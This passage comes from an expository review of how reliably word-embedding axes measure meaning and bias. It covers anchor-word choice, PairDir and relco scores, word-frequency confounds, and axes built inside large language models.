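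Court opinions are long, and a word can be common in one opinion and rare everywhere else. If a single case about a pregnant prisoner uses "incarceration" thirty times, a bootstrap sample contains either all thirty uses or none. Antoniak and Mimno found less variation when they resampled single sentences instead of whole documents, and more when they cut a collection to a fifth of its size. Rare words are the least stable, but Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018) found in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings* that even words with 100 to 200 occurrences are often unstable.

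Scores on an axis should be steadier than these lists, because a tiny change in a word's cosine can drop it out of a top ten, while an axis averages the errors of many anchor words. That averaging doesn't correct errors in the word being scored. If the vector for "skinny" is wrong, its score will be unreliable even with 40 anchor pairs. The Ninth Circuit collection has about 20 million words, roughly a thousandth of what Kozlowski and colleagues had for their smallest decade. Their narrow intervals are believable for that amount of text, but a study of one court or one section of a newspaper can't assume that its own would be as narrow.

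Antoniak and Mimno recommend training on about 20 bootstrap samples and reporting the average and the spread, which gave stable results in every case they tried. Repeated training takes a lot of computation on a large corpus. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (2024) gives an estimate for GloVe that takes less. It holds the vectors for the context words fixed after training, so each remaining word vector is the solution to a regression, and the usual regression formulas give its error. This error reflects uncertainty in the word counts, whereas the bootstrap measures uncertainty from the choice of documents.

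Averaging doesn't remove every error. Suppose Democrats and Republicans in Congress use "immigration" in exactly the same way. The two true vectors are identical, so any error in estimating them can only make them look different. Green, Hobbs and colleagues show in *Measuring Distances in High Dimensional Spaces* that this bias can be considerable for both distances and cosines. The bias is largest for small groups, and an average over many noisy distances is still too large. By the same reasoning, noise in the anchor words' vectors pushes the angle between two axes towards 90 degrees, which could make two qualities look less related in a decade with less surviving text.

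### Modelling choices that mattered less

Political scientists have found more reassuring results. In *Word Embeddings*, Spirling and Rodriguez (2019) varied the number of neighbouring words counted as context, the length of the vectors, and whether they trained the vectors on the Congressional Record or used ready-made ones trained on other text. With some caveats, their results held across these choices and in political texts of other sizes and languages. They also ran a kind of Turing test, in which human judges compared the words a model placed nearest to a political term with the words people had listed for it. The ready-made vectors did about as well as the human lists, or better.

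This doesn't contradict the court example. Spirling and Rodriguez also found that random starts can produce quite different lists of nearest words, so they averaged over ten runs. They tested which words are close to each other, and didn't construct axes or vary anchor words.

Ready-made vectors also avoid the retraining problem, since everyone who downloads the file gets the same numbers. Stoltz, Taylor and Dudley (2024), in *A Tool Kit for Relation Induction in Text Analysis*, list this consistency as one advantage. It is a weak form of reliability, because everyone also gets the same errors. And a researcher can't use vectors trained on web pages to learn what the judges of one court associate with pregnancy.

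### Where published anchor words came from

Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 lists of anchor words, which they call seeds, from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. Where they could identify a source, they sorted it into one of seven types. Many papers used more than one:

| Source of the words | Papers, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Extracted from the corpus under study | 7 |
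| Reused from earlier bias research | 7 |
| Borrowed from psychology and other social sciences | 6 |
| Chosen by hand | 5 |
| Adapted from dictionaries and similar resources | 3 |
| Crowdsourced | 2 |
| Taken from population data, such as a census | 2 |

Reusing a list of anchor words makes a new study comparable with an old one, but a list that worked on Google News may contain words that are rare in book reviews or have another meaning there. Antoniak and Mimno found that sources for more than one project contradicted each other, and they couldn't find the full word list for one paper.

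Some word lists already contain the association a researcher might use them to test. A crowdsourced list for ugliness includes "fat", "chubby" and "wrinkled", so a researcher who used it to test whether a newspaper portrays old or heavy people as ugly would be partly assuming the answer. A list for domestic work includes "mom" and "mum", which would link housework to women in any corpus. "Unpleasant", a much-reused list from psychology, includes "poverty", "jail" and "cancer", so a group that often appears in stories about poverty will score as unpleasant even if the writers are sympathetic.

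### What happens when the list changes

Antoniak and Mimno then tested the lists on three collections: New York Times articles from April to June 2016, Wikipedia articles, and reader reviews from Goodreads. They trained word2vec on 20 bootstrap samples of each. In one test, they imagined a scholar comparing whether reviews of romance novels or reviews of history and biography portray women more negatively. They took six published lists of female words and computed how close each list was to the average of the vectors for a set of unpleasant words.

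The six lists gave similar answers for the romance reviews but very different ones for the history and biography reviews. A scholar comparing the genres would therefore find a clear difference with some lists and none with others. But the lists aren't all meant to be interchangeable. One has "woman", "she" and "her", while another has stereotypically female roles such as "nanny", "librarians" and "socialite". Some of the disagreement therefore comes from measuring two different things under the label "female". This is more a problem of definition than of reliability, but it still affects researchers who choose a list by its label.

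How the words are paired can also matter. Bolukbasi and colleagues found their gender direction by taking the first principal component of the pair differences. One component clearly dominated with the original pairs, such as man-woman and he-she, but none did after Antoniak and Mimno shuffled them. This makes sense, because "father" minus "mother" cancels out parenthood, while "father" minus "she" leaves it in. For Kozlowski and colleagues' class pairs, the first component instead explained more of the variance after shuffling. Shuffling lists of names made no significant difference.

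An axis that averages the pair differences avoids this problem completely. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the vectors of the two words in pair $i$, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - q_i) = \bar{p} - \bar{q}$$

where $\bar{p}$ and $\bar{q}$ are the averages of the two poles. The right-hand side is the same whichever words go together. The shuffling result is thus a warning about principal components, and it doesn't count against the class and gender axes that Kozlowski and colleagues built.

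Any method works poorly when its two word lists are too similar. Antoniak and Mimno generated many artificial lists, each consisting of a random noun and its four nearest neighbours, and paired them up. The more similar the two lists were, the less variance the first component explained (correlation -0.67). They also ranked the whole vocabulary along each axis and computed how far apart the two lists' average ranks were, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the Wikipedia vectors, words for career and for family scored 0.93, and male and female relatives scored 0.91. Two published lists of "black" and "white" surnames scored 0.05 because they are so similar that both contain "Harris" and "Robinson".

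The corpus can distort an axis even when the anchors are sensible. In the newspaper vectors, the gender axis was built from he-she and man-woman. The words nearest its masculine end were "his" and "himself", followed by "Syndergaard" (Noah Syndergaard, who was pitching for the New York Mets that spring), "baseball" and "pitching". The axis partly tracked baseball because the collection covered only eleven weeks, all in the baseball season.

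Van der Togt, Tiyavorabun and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, repeated these experiments, writing all the software themselves because the original code wasn't public. They confirmed that published lists of female words disagree, that shuffled gender pairs give a less clear direction, and that lists that are similar to each other give weaker directions. Their ranking of lists by separation almost matched the original. The masculine end of their gender direction also included the names of two more Mets pitchers. They could not reproduce the vocabulary sizes, and a few results differed slightly. Since they used the same texts and asked Antoniak about many details, the reproduction shows that the calculations were sound but doesn't extend the findings to new corpora.

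There is also evidence that the choice of anchors often matters little. Joseph and Morgan found that most changes of anchors barely affected the match with surveys, and Kozlowski and colleagues found little difference in accuracy between 10 and 40 pairs. But Kozlowski and colleagues drew their shorter and longer lists from the same pool of thesaurus entries, so their comparison doesn't test whether another team's pool would give similar results.

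### PairDir

Boutyline and Johnston proposed a way to check a list before using it in *Forging Better Axes* (2023). If every anchor pair expresses the same contrast, the difference vectors should be roughly parallel. Their score, PairDir, is the average cosine between all the difference vectors:

$$\text{PairDir} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(d_i, d_j), \qquad d_i = p_i - q_i$$

It is 1 if all the differences are parallel and about 0 if they have nothing in common. A tutorial for text2map, a package for analysing text in the programming language R, computes it for a soft-hard axis in the Google News vectors, with eight pairs that Kozlowski and colleagues had used. The score for a single pair is the average cosine between its difference vector and the other seven:

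| Anchor pair | Score |
|---|---|
| soft-hard | 0.297 |
| softest-hardest | 0.256 |
| softer-harder | 0.229 |
| supple-tough | 0.192 |
| fluffy-firm | 0.144 |
| pliable-rigid | 0.124 |
| mushy-solid | 0.110 |
| delicate-dense | -0.004 |
| Average (PairDir) | 0.169 |

An average of 0.169 looks poor, but the axis is more reliable than its individual pairs. Psychologists have a formula for the same situation in tests, where single questions correlate weakly but the total score is dependable. With $n$ pairs and an average cosine of $r$, the expected cosine between two axes built from two different lists of the same quality is

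$$\frac{nr}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

For eight pairs at 0.169, this gives 0.62. Ten such pairs would give 0.67, and forty would give 0.89. Each added pair raises the result by less than the one before, which helps explain why a single pair did so badly in Kozlowski and colleagues' tests while ten did nearly as well as forty.

The worst pair in the table is "delicate" and "dense", which aren't really opposites and whose difference has nothing in common with the other pairs' differences. Removing this pair raises PairDir from 0.169 to 0.226 and the expected agreement between two such lists from 0.62 to 0.67, even though each list then has one fewer pair.

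Boutyline and Johnston replaced "delicate" instead. They tried each of the roughly 100,000 words in their vocabulary in its place, kept the 100 with the highest PairDir scores, and looked through these for the word that, paired with "dense", best fitted the idea of softness. The text2map tutorial demonstrates the search with 100 random words, and the best of them are "vomitous", at 0.057, and "doosras", a type of delivery in cricket. Even these scores are inflated, because the code leaves delicate-dense in the list while it tests the replacements, and two differences that both subtract "dense" are bound to resemble each other. If the cosine between those two is around 0.5 and the other seven cosines are zero, the average over all eight is about 0.06, roughly what the best candidates scored.

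### Is it circular to choose words by their score?

Boutyline and Johnston report that PairDir explained the accuracy of axes better than other reliability scores did, which is a good reason to check it and to be suspicious of a list that scores badly. Choosing words to raise the score is riskier, because a researcher who does this can only find words that agree with those already on the list. If most of the original pairs contrast pleasant with unpleasant, the researcher will tend to add another pleasant word, and may throw out the one pair that captured the intended meaning.

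The soft-hard scores have a milder version of this problem, because the three best pairs are forms of the same two words. Their differences are nearly parallel because "softer" and "softest" share most of their meaning with "soft", so adding them gives little evidence of whether the axis also covers mushy and supple things. A list made only of such near-copies would have an excellent PairDir, but it would consistently measure the peculiarities of one word pair.

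Searching 100,000 words also turns up some that match the axis by chance. Among that many random directions in a 300-dimensional space, the best match would have a cosine of about 0.25 with any given axis. If a researcher picks words for their high PairDir, the finished list's high PairDir is not independent evidence that the list is good. Having a person read the top 100 helps guard against nonsense, but it relies on the same judgement that put delicate-dense on the list. A fairer test would recompute the score with vectors trained on different text, or compare the old and new axes with human ratings that were not used in the search.

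A high PairDir doesn't show that the pairs are well matched. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) uses the same average cosine and compares it with the value for shuffled pairs. If the words at one pole lie in one region of the space and the words at the other pole lie in another, the differences will be roughly parallel however we pair them. This is a problem for solving analogies, where France must go with Paris and not with London. It is acceptable for an axis, because the average difference is the same however the words are paired.

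### The anchor reliability coefficient

PairDir only compares anchors with one another. *A Simulation-Based Slope Metric for Anchor List Reliability in Word Embedding Spaces* (Taylor, Stoltz and colleagues, 2026) introduces the anchor reliability coefficient, or relco, which compares anchors with other words as well. A program generates a series of artificial documents. The first consists largely of anchor words, and each later one has a smaller share of them. The program then measures how similar each document is to the axis. Relco is the slope of a straight line fitted to these similarities as a function of the share of anchor words.

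In an invented example, anchor words make up 100, 75, 50, 25 and 0 per cent of the text in five documents. If the documents' similarities to the axis are 0.60, 0.46, 0.31, 0.14 and 0.02, the slope of similarity against the proportion of anchor words is 0.59, so replacing unrelated words with anchors steadily raises a document's similarity to the axis. The slope is only 0.10 if the similarities are 0.12, 0.10, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.02, and the anchors then hardly stand out from ordinary vocabulary.

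The *test_anchors* function in text2map computes both scores. According to its documentation, it runs 100 simulations by default and gives a confidence interval. The user supplies the non-anchor words, which can be random, unrelated or chosen for their distinctiveness. Relco also works where PairDir can't, such as for a concept with only one pole, which a researcher represents by averaging the vectors of words like "poverty" and "hardship". Taylor and colleagues checked Relco against sources outside the vectors, namely dictionaries compiled by experts and by crowds, and social media posts that experts had annotated.

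However, a slope above zero is weak evidence that the axis is meaningful, because the anchors helped to build the axis and will align with it even if they are meaningless. In an idealised case with eight pairs of random words, all at right angles, each anchor has a cosine of 0.25 with the axis, in the direction of its own pole, while an unrelated word has a cosine of zero. The software's default test checks only whether the slope differs from zero. It would be better to compare the slope with those of random lists of the same length, and the revised version of the paper includes baselines for judging how large a slope should be.

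### Why a reliable axis can be the wrong one

Both scores can be high because the anchor pairs share an unintended contrast. Suppose each pair difference is the sum of three perpendicular parts: the intended contrast, with length 1; an unintended contrast shared by all the pairs, with length 2; and a remainder specific to that pair, with squared length 5. PairDir is the squared length of the shared parts divided by the total squared length, or (1 + 4)/10 = 0.5. Averaging 40 pairs nearly eliminates the remainder, but the resulting axis has a cosine of only 0.44 with the intended contrast.

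If the pairs lack the unwanted contrast but are otherwise the same, PairDir drops to 1/6 (0.17), about what the soft-hard list scored. Yet the average of 40 such pairs has a cosine of 0.94 with the intended contrast. Anyone who chose between the two lists by PairDir would therefore pick the worse one. Relco wouldn't help either, because the unwanted contrast makes the anchors on the first list stand out more sharply from other words.

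Antoniak and Mimno's artificial word lists show that a clean separation between two lists doesn't make the axis between them meaningful. In the New York Times vectors, one of the highest-scoring combinations paired "mile", "miles", "yards", "yard" and "feet" with "example", "instance", "purposes", "explanation" and "shorthand". The separation was almost perfect when averaged over 20 bootstrap samples, so the choice of documents and the random start can't explain it. Every word in the newspaper has a score on that axis, but it is unclear what the score measures.

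A meaningless axis is harder to notice when it has a plausible label than when it runs from "yards" to "explanations." Kozlowski and colleagues had to ask people about class to find out how loosely their class axis matched people's views.

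## Can an axis measure something other than its label says?

An axis built from first names to measure racial prejudice can instead measure how often people write those names. This can happen even when its anchors are sensible and its scores are consistent across samples. Researchers call name frequency a confound in this case because it changes along with the quality the axis is meant to measure.

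### Word frequency

*Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues, 2022) tests whether a region's language reflects racial prejudice there. The researchers collected 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. Many areas had too few tweets to train good vectors from scratch, so the researchers first trained word2vec on about a million tweets sampled evenly from all the areas. They then made a copy of the model for each area and continued training it on 500,000 local tweets. They did this five times and averaged the results.

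They scored each area with the word embedding association test, or WEAT, which Caliskan and colleagues had devised. It uses a set $A$ of names typical of white Americans, a set $B$ of names typical of black Americans, and lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. Each word $w$ on those lists gets the score

$$s(w) = \underset{a \in A}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(w,a) - \underset{b \in B}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(w,b)$$

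An area's anti-black score is the sum of $s(w)$ over the pleasant words minus the sum over the unpleasant words. If all vectors have length one, $s(w)$ is the word's projection onto an axis from black names to white names, times a constant. WEAT is therefore a form of axis measure.

The team compared these scores with five measures of prejudice or segregation in the same areas. These are the standardised regression coefficients, which without controls are simply correlations:

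| Controls | Implicit bias | Explicit bias | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Residential segregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.23 | -0.19 | -0.23 | -0.19 |
| Standard controls | 0.22 | 0.14 | -0.10 | -0.18 | -0.12 |
| Share of black residents | 0.12 | 0.16 | -0.09 | -0.12 | -0.12 |
| Frequency of black names | 0.06 | 0.10 | -0.05 | -0.08 | -0.12 |

The standard controls include poverty, education and population density. Every coefficient in the first two rows is statistically significant, but three of the five have the wrong sign, so areas with more racial resentment had *lower* anti-black scores. None of the five remained significant once van Loon and colleagues controlled for how often black names appeared relative to white ones. They think WEAT had only measured how rare black names were. A study without that control might have reported that tweets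 reveal a region's racial attitudes. The explanation works less well for segregation, whose coefficient was -0.12 whether they used the standard controls or controlled for name frequency.

The proposed reason is that people use positive words more often than negative ones, and words of similar frequency tend to have similar vectors. Common names then end up closer to pleasant words and rare names closer to unpleasant ones, regardless of what people write about those who have these names. Black names are rare in tweets from areas with few black residents, and the size of the black population is related to racial attitudes for other reasons.

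Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* that a word's frequency alone can change its score. They randomly shuffled all the words in the English Wikipedia, which kept each word's frequency but destroyed its contexts. They then trained new vectors on the shuffled text and measured gender bias. A sound measure would have found none, but with both word2vec and GloVe, common words still came out as male. The likely cause is that the male anchors are more frequent than the female ones, since "he" occurs 11.8 million times in that text and "she" 3.5 million.

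*Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (Valentini, Sosa and colleagues, 2022) left the text in order and changed only the frequency of "he", by deleting random sentences that contained it. When "he" became rare enough, GloVe placed "war" and "battle" further towards the female side than "hostess". Scores on the rich-poor and African-European axes shifted similarly. Word2vec, which Kozlowski and colleagues used, was less sensitive, and its scores shifted mainly for the most frequent words. Each of these axes used a single anchor pair. Averaging many pairs should help unless the more frequent word is always at the same pole.

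Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing anchors with similar average frequencies at the two poles. They can also avoid vectors altogether and count which words occur near the anchors, using the score

$$\log \frac{P(w \mid A)}{P(w \mid B)}$$

where $P(w \mid A)$ is the probability of finding $w$ near an anchor from set $A$. If "nurse" makes up 30 of every million words near female anchors and 10 of every million near male ones, its score is log 3, or about 1.1. If people wrote "he" twice as often in the same contexts, the score would stay the same. In the shuffled Wikipedia this measure showed no clear dependence on frequency, though it leaned slightly male throughout. Its weakness is that it is noisy for rare words and misses associations between words that share neighbours but seldom occur together.

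Researchers who compare regions, as van Loon and colleagues did, can also control for the frequency of the anchors. A fairly extensive set of ordinary controls had not removed the false correlations, which worried van Loon and colleagues because those controls might also fail against confounds nobody has thought of.

Frequency affects language models too, but its effect on value scores is less consistent. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, studied 3,757 American first names in four early models (BERT, GPT-2, T5 and XLNet). In Wikipedia, the median white man's name occurred 28,455 times and the median black woman's name 1,566 times. Wolfe and Caliskan put each name into the same short sentence and compared its vector with those of pleasant and unpleasant words. Among non-white names in BERT, the correlation between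 frequency and pleasantness was 0.49 with lists of 25 words but -0.02 with lists of eight. In GPT-2 it was close to zero with either list.

Wolfe and Caliskan also found that, in all four models, the vectors of rare names changed less from one sentence to another. They take this as a sign that the models had overfitted to the few contexts in which those names appeared. The models also split rare names into pieces more often. BERT kept 62 per cent of white men's names whole but only 8 per cent of black women's names. Since Wolfe and Caliskan averaged the vectors of the pieces, comparing groups of names partly means comparing whole words with averages of pieces.

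More recent work has found frequency effects elsewhere in these systems. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that two open models represent a factual relation as a consistent direction only if the words involved occurred together often enough in training. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) tested ten reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. On a prompt about the "best" thing, all ten gave higher scores to more frequent words. This effect remained in only two models after the researchers controlled for sentiment, so most of it may be because positive words are common. On a prompt about the "worst" thing, however, it remained in eight. A researcher could mistake this effect of word frequency for a preference about what the words refer to.

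### Unequal poles

A score of zero on an axis can be read as neutral only if ordinary words score around zero. *Whose Centre Holds?* (2026) tests this for race axes that run between African and European first names. *Anchoring race* had found that axes built from such names were more stable than those built from other racial anchors and agreed best with human ratings. *Whose Centre Holds?* uses three sets of word vectors, trained on Google News, on South African news, and on a mixture of Wikipedia and other text called Wiki-News.

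Researchers projected 180 everyday words, meant to be racially neutral, onto each race axis. In the Wiki-News embeddings, at least 99 per cent of the words fell on the white side. In the other two sets of embeddings, the words usually leaned the same way, but much less. On the axis that pooled all the names, where negative scores are on the white side, their average score was -0.04, compared with -0.31 in Wiki-News. The words still leaned white on the pooled axis in all 1,000 repetitions using a random 80 per cent of the names. The researchers connect this with sociological work on whiteness as an unmarked norm, meaning that people mention race mainly when someone isn't white.

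Word frequency may explain more of the lean than the researchers allow. They calculate that it accounts for less than 17 per cent of the variation in the scores, but they deliberately chose common words, and differences among common words are weak evidence of how far being common shifts the whole group. When they used 189 rare words instead, the lean nearly vanished in the South African vectors and turned slightly towards the black pole in Google News. Only Wiki-News still leaned clearly towards the white pole.

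It is also unclear how neutral the 180 words were. The researchers had GPT-5 generate candidates, removed those with plausible racial associations, and asked five people to rate the rest from 1 (clearly neutral) to 4 (clearly racially associated). On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the raters' agreement was -0.03. The researchers kept words with an average rating of 2 or less, but averages of such inconsistent ratings are a poor filter. The low agreement doesn't show that the words were racially loaded, because if nearly all of them were neutral, the raters had few real differences to agree on. A few racially associated words couldn't put 99 per cent of a list on one side, though they could affect the small leans in the other two sets.

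A lean of this kind adds roughly the same amount to every word's score, so it undermines claims about which side a word is on, but not comparisons between words. For example, Arseniev-Koehler and Foster's result that words for fatness are feminine depends on the zero point, but the difference they found between "slender" and "skinny" does not. The zero point can be moved to the average word. *SensePOLAR* (Engler, Sikdar and colleagues, 2023) does this by subtracting the average word's scores from every word's scores.

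*Whose Centre Holds?* also tests whether the two poles contribute equally. For each neutral word, it computes the similarity to the African names alone, the similarity to the European names alone, and the score on the full axis. It then uses each similarity to predict the axis score. If one predicts it much better, the paper says the axis "overshoots" that pole. In Google News, similarity to Nigerian names explained 62 percentage points more of the variation in axis scores than similarity to European names did. In the South African vectors the white pole dominated, and in Wiki-News the result changed with the sample of names.

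In 87 per cent of the comparisons, the words varied more in their similarity to the overshot pole than to the other pole. This is largely arithmetic, because the axis score is roughly one similarity minus the other. If similarity to African names has a standard deviation of 3, similarity to European names has a standard deviation of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, the variance of the difference is 9 + 1 = 10, and similarity to African names accounts for 90 per cent of it. Overshoot is therefore weak evidence about culture, but it does indicate that a "race" score in Google News mostly reflects how close a word is to African names. Reporting the two similarities beside the axis score would make this visible. The separate similarities can't replace the axis score, because Grand and colleagues found that scores from a single pole barely matched human ratings.

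### Several senses and similar opposites

First names avoid a problem with the more obvious anchors "black" and "white", which are also colours. An axis between those two words may separate coal from snow as well as Black people from white people. Engler and colleagues used BERT to build a separate axis for each sense. They took example sentences for each sense from WordNet, a dictionary database, and averaged the vectors that BERT computed for the word in those sentences. They then subtracted the average for the opposite word in the same sense. "Snow" and "coal" were neutral on the ethnicity axis and far apart on the colour axis. These few words were hand-picked, so they illustrate the method more than they test it.

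*Sense Embeddings are also Biased* (2022) uses whole sentences to separate the racial sense of "black" from the color sense. It compares how likely a model is to produce "Black people are arrogant" and "Black people are friendly", then does the same for a black dress that is ugly or elegant. If the unpleasant version were more likely in both cases, race alone could not explain the difference.

Opposites also appear in many of the same contexts, so the difference between their vectors is small and errors in either vector make up a larger share of that difference. Adding each anchor's nearest neighbours to the list can make this worse. *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes* (Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman, 2022) gives the example of an axis from "green" to "experienced", where the neighbours of "green" include "red" but not "inexperienced".

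They solved this by finding sentences in which a word's opposite would not fit. "The soup was too ..." could end with "hot" or "cold", but "hot" would not fit in "she shivered in the ... wind". For each adjective, they collected up to 1,000 Wikipedia sentences, hid the adjective and had BERT predict the missing word. They discarded sentences where antonyms were more likely than synonyms, and averaged BERT's vectors over the 100 sentences where synonyms were most likely.

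To check an axis, they left out one adjective at a time and tested whether it fell on its own side of an axis built from the others. With BERT, 512 of 723 axes passed at both poles, compared with 503 for ordinary GloVe vectors. BERT's result depended on rescaling its dimensions to have equal spread, and only 436 axes passed without this step. BERT also had trouble separating "lower-class" from "upper-class", so the method would not obviously improve on the sociologists' class axes. The method did better in a human evaluation, where three students ranked five methods by how well their axes described groups of occupations. Its average rank was 2.0, against 3.5 for GloVe.

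An axis measures association, even with better sentences. In Lucy and colleagues' results, health occupations scored highest on the pole that contained "unhealthy" and "asthmatic", presumably because doctors and nurses work among sick people. The score describes the text correctly, but it would be a mistake to conclude from it that doctors are unhealthy.

### Gender without the gender axis

A score of zero doesn't show that a property is absent from the vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the gender direction from their vectors, so that words such as "nurse" scored zero on it. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 500 words that had originally scored most female and the 500 that had scored most male, and sorted their altered vectors into two clusters without using gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original gender with 92.5 per cent accuracy, compared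 with 99.9 per cent before the removal.

Gonen and Goldberg also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words, and it correctly classified 88.9 per cent of 4,000 others. They repeated both tests on vectors from another team, which had tried during training to confine gender to one removable entry. On those vectors, the clusters were 85.6 per cent accurate and the classifier 96.5 per cent.

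Removing one direction out of 300 hardly changes the distances between words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Some of these words would be neighbours even in a society without gender stereotypes, because nurses and caregivers do similar work. The experiments therefore don't prove that the vectors contain a second, hidden gender axis. But a program that screens job applications could learn to separate typically male jobs from typically female ones. Gonen and Goldberg write that the gender direction measures a word's gender association but "does not determine it".

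*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) proves that removing all the difference vectors of a set of word pairs is equivalent to training on text that is unbiased with respect to those pairs, provided the word vectors reproduce the statistics of the text exactly. The proof covers only the chosen pairs. "Policeman" minus "policewoman" may point in a different direction from "man" minus "woman", so removing the second doesn't necessarily remove the first.

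### Association tests that mislead

Ethayarajh and colleagues also found two flaws in WEAT. First, it requires anchors of equal frequency. In word2vec and GloVe, frequent words have longer vectors, and cosine similarity divides by vector length. Suppose a word's vector has length 4 and its dot product with each of two anchors is 6, which means it is equally associated with both in the text. If the anchors have lengths 3 and 2, the cosines are 6/12 = 0.5 and 6/8 = 0.75, so the word appears more strongly associated with the second anchor.

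The second flaw concerns the effect size, which is the difference between the average scores of two groups of words, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores. If each group contains one word, the standard deviation is half the difference, so the effect size is always 2 or -2, the most extreme values possible. "Dog" and "cat" differed by only 0.001 with the anchors "womanly" and "manly", but the effect size was still 2. "Door" came out as more male than "curtain" with the anchors "masculine" and "feminine", but as more female with "man" and "woman".

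Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, but these arguments don't support so strong a claim. Wolfe and Caliskan point out that the test is meant for lists of at least eight words, and with lists that long the effect size is no longer fixed at its maximum. Unequal word frequencies still distort results for longer lists, but they can raise or lower a score.

The proposed replacement, the relational inner product association, scales the axis to length one but leaves the word's vector at its original length. For word2vec with one anchor pair, the score is proportional to the log ratio used in the counting method if the vectors fit the text exactly. Ethayarajh and colleagues could therefore compare the gender association in the vectors with the association in the text. For 200 randomly chosen neutral words, the average strength was about the same in both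 (0.119 and 0.125). For 68 stereotyped words, it was 0.450 in the vectors and 0.253 in the text. "Nurse" scored -0.19 in the text and -1.05 in the vectors, where negative means female.

They attribute the increase to indirect similarity, which comes from shared neighbours. This is an error if a researcher wants to know how often people write about nurses as women, but not necessarily if the aim is to capture wider cultural associations. The new measure would need rethinking for language models, because earlier studies cited in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) found that frequent tokens in these models have shorter vectors than rare ones, the reverse of word2vec.

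### What a correlation with human ratings would catch

Human ratings can expose a confound, but this depends partly on which words people rate and what they are asked about them. Ratings would reveal that a black-white axis also measures colour if the list included "snow" and "coal", but probably not if it contained only first names. Asking people how healthy doctors are would show that doctors aren't unhealthy, while asking how strongly doctors bring illness to mind would not.

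If word frequency is unrelated to the human ratings, it adds noise and lowers an axis's correlation with them. But pleasant words are common, so a good-bad axis that partly tracks frequency could agree better with the ratings for that reason. The regional anti-black scores correlated with measures of people's implicit and explicit bias, so a researcher who had checked only those two measures would have accepted the scores.

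The correlation between axis scores and human ratings stays the same if every score is raised by the same amount or multiplied by the same positive number. It therefore can't show whether an axis is shifted towards one pole or exaggerates the differences between labels. In Joseph and Morgan's survey, people estimated on average that 47 per cent of criminals and 42 per cent of thugs are black, and gave lower figures for every other label. Although all these averages are below 50 per cent, an axis could put half of the labels on the black side and still correlate perfectly with them. Checking the axis's zero point requires comparing it with the midpoint of the human scale.

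Comparing an axis with human ratings also can't detect associations that lie outside the axis. Joseph and Morgan found no detectable correlation between human ratings of occupations and the gender direction in Bolukbasi and colleagues' altered vectors, but Gonen and Goldberg could still recover most words' original gender associations from those vectors.

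## Do the same axes work inside large language models?

Researchers can build an axis inside a language model from its input vectors, the fixed starting vectors of its tokens, or from the hidden states that its layers compute. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) uses input vectors, and *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) uses hidden states. Austin Kozlowski also led the study of class, and Andrei Boutyline helped develop PairDir.

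Both studies compare the axes with Boutyline and Johnston's online survey of 1,750 people, roughly representative of the US population. The survey reused the 360 words and 20 scales of the 1958 semantic differential survey and added scales for social qualities, such as free-unfree and equal-unequal. Each person rated only part of the list, so about 24 people rated each word on each scale.

### Axes in the input vectors

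Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline mainly used Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, in sizes of 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. For each axis, they took ten anchor pairs, scaled each pair's difference to length one so that every pair counted equally, and averaged the ten differences. They could score only words that the models store as a single token, which left 301 of the 360 words.

They also dropped 12 of the survey's 40 scales. Some nearly duplicated others, but they dropped liberal-conservative because its ratings varied too much and deserving-undeserving because they had too few antonym pairs for it. Someone auditing a model's values might well want those two scales, and the study can't show whether axes for them would work.

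On the other 28 scales, the correlations between the words' scores and human ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Llama and Qwen models gave similar but somewhat weaker results. The word2vec axes for the 1950s had done about as well on nearly the same words. This comparison is rough because the raters and some of the scales differ, but the input vectors of a modern chatbot don't seem to order words much better than the older vectors did.

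Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline checked the angles between axes against survey ratings, which the study of class did not have. For every pair of the 28 axes, they took the cosine between the two axes in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and the correlation between people's ratings on the same two scales. Across the 378 pairs, these two measures had a correlation of 0.76. For example, if people tend to rate kind things as soft, the model's kind-cruel and soft-hard axes tend to point in similar directions. Many of the cosines were below 0.05, but many others were between 0.1 and 0.3, well above the value of about 0.02 that is typical for two random directions in a space of 3,000 dimensions.

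The axes overlap so much that a few dimensions explain a large share of the variation in the scores. In the Gemma models, three principal components explained 40 to 55 per cent of the variance across the 28 axes, whereas they would have explained 11 per cent if the axes had been unrelated. The largest component ran from bad to good in both the survey and the models. The second resembled Osgood's potency in the survey, but in the models it ran from bland and blank to savoury and colourful. The third roughly matched Osgood's activity in both.

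### Axes in the middle layers

Researchers who monitor or steer a language model usually work with its middle layers, so Kozlowski and Boutyline repeated the comparison there. A word has no fixed vector at that depth, so they made one by putting each word into four short prompts. One prompt asked the model to talk about the word, another asked for its associations with the word, and a third asked what it thinks of on hearing the word. The fourth asked for a definition and supplied the beginning of the answer. They averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in each prompt at a single layer, then averaged the four results. They made vectors for the anchor words in the same way and subtracted them as before.

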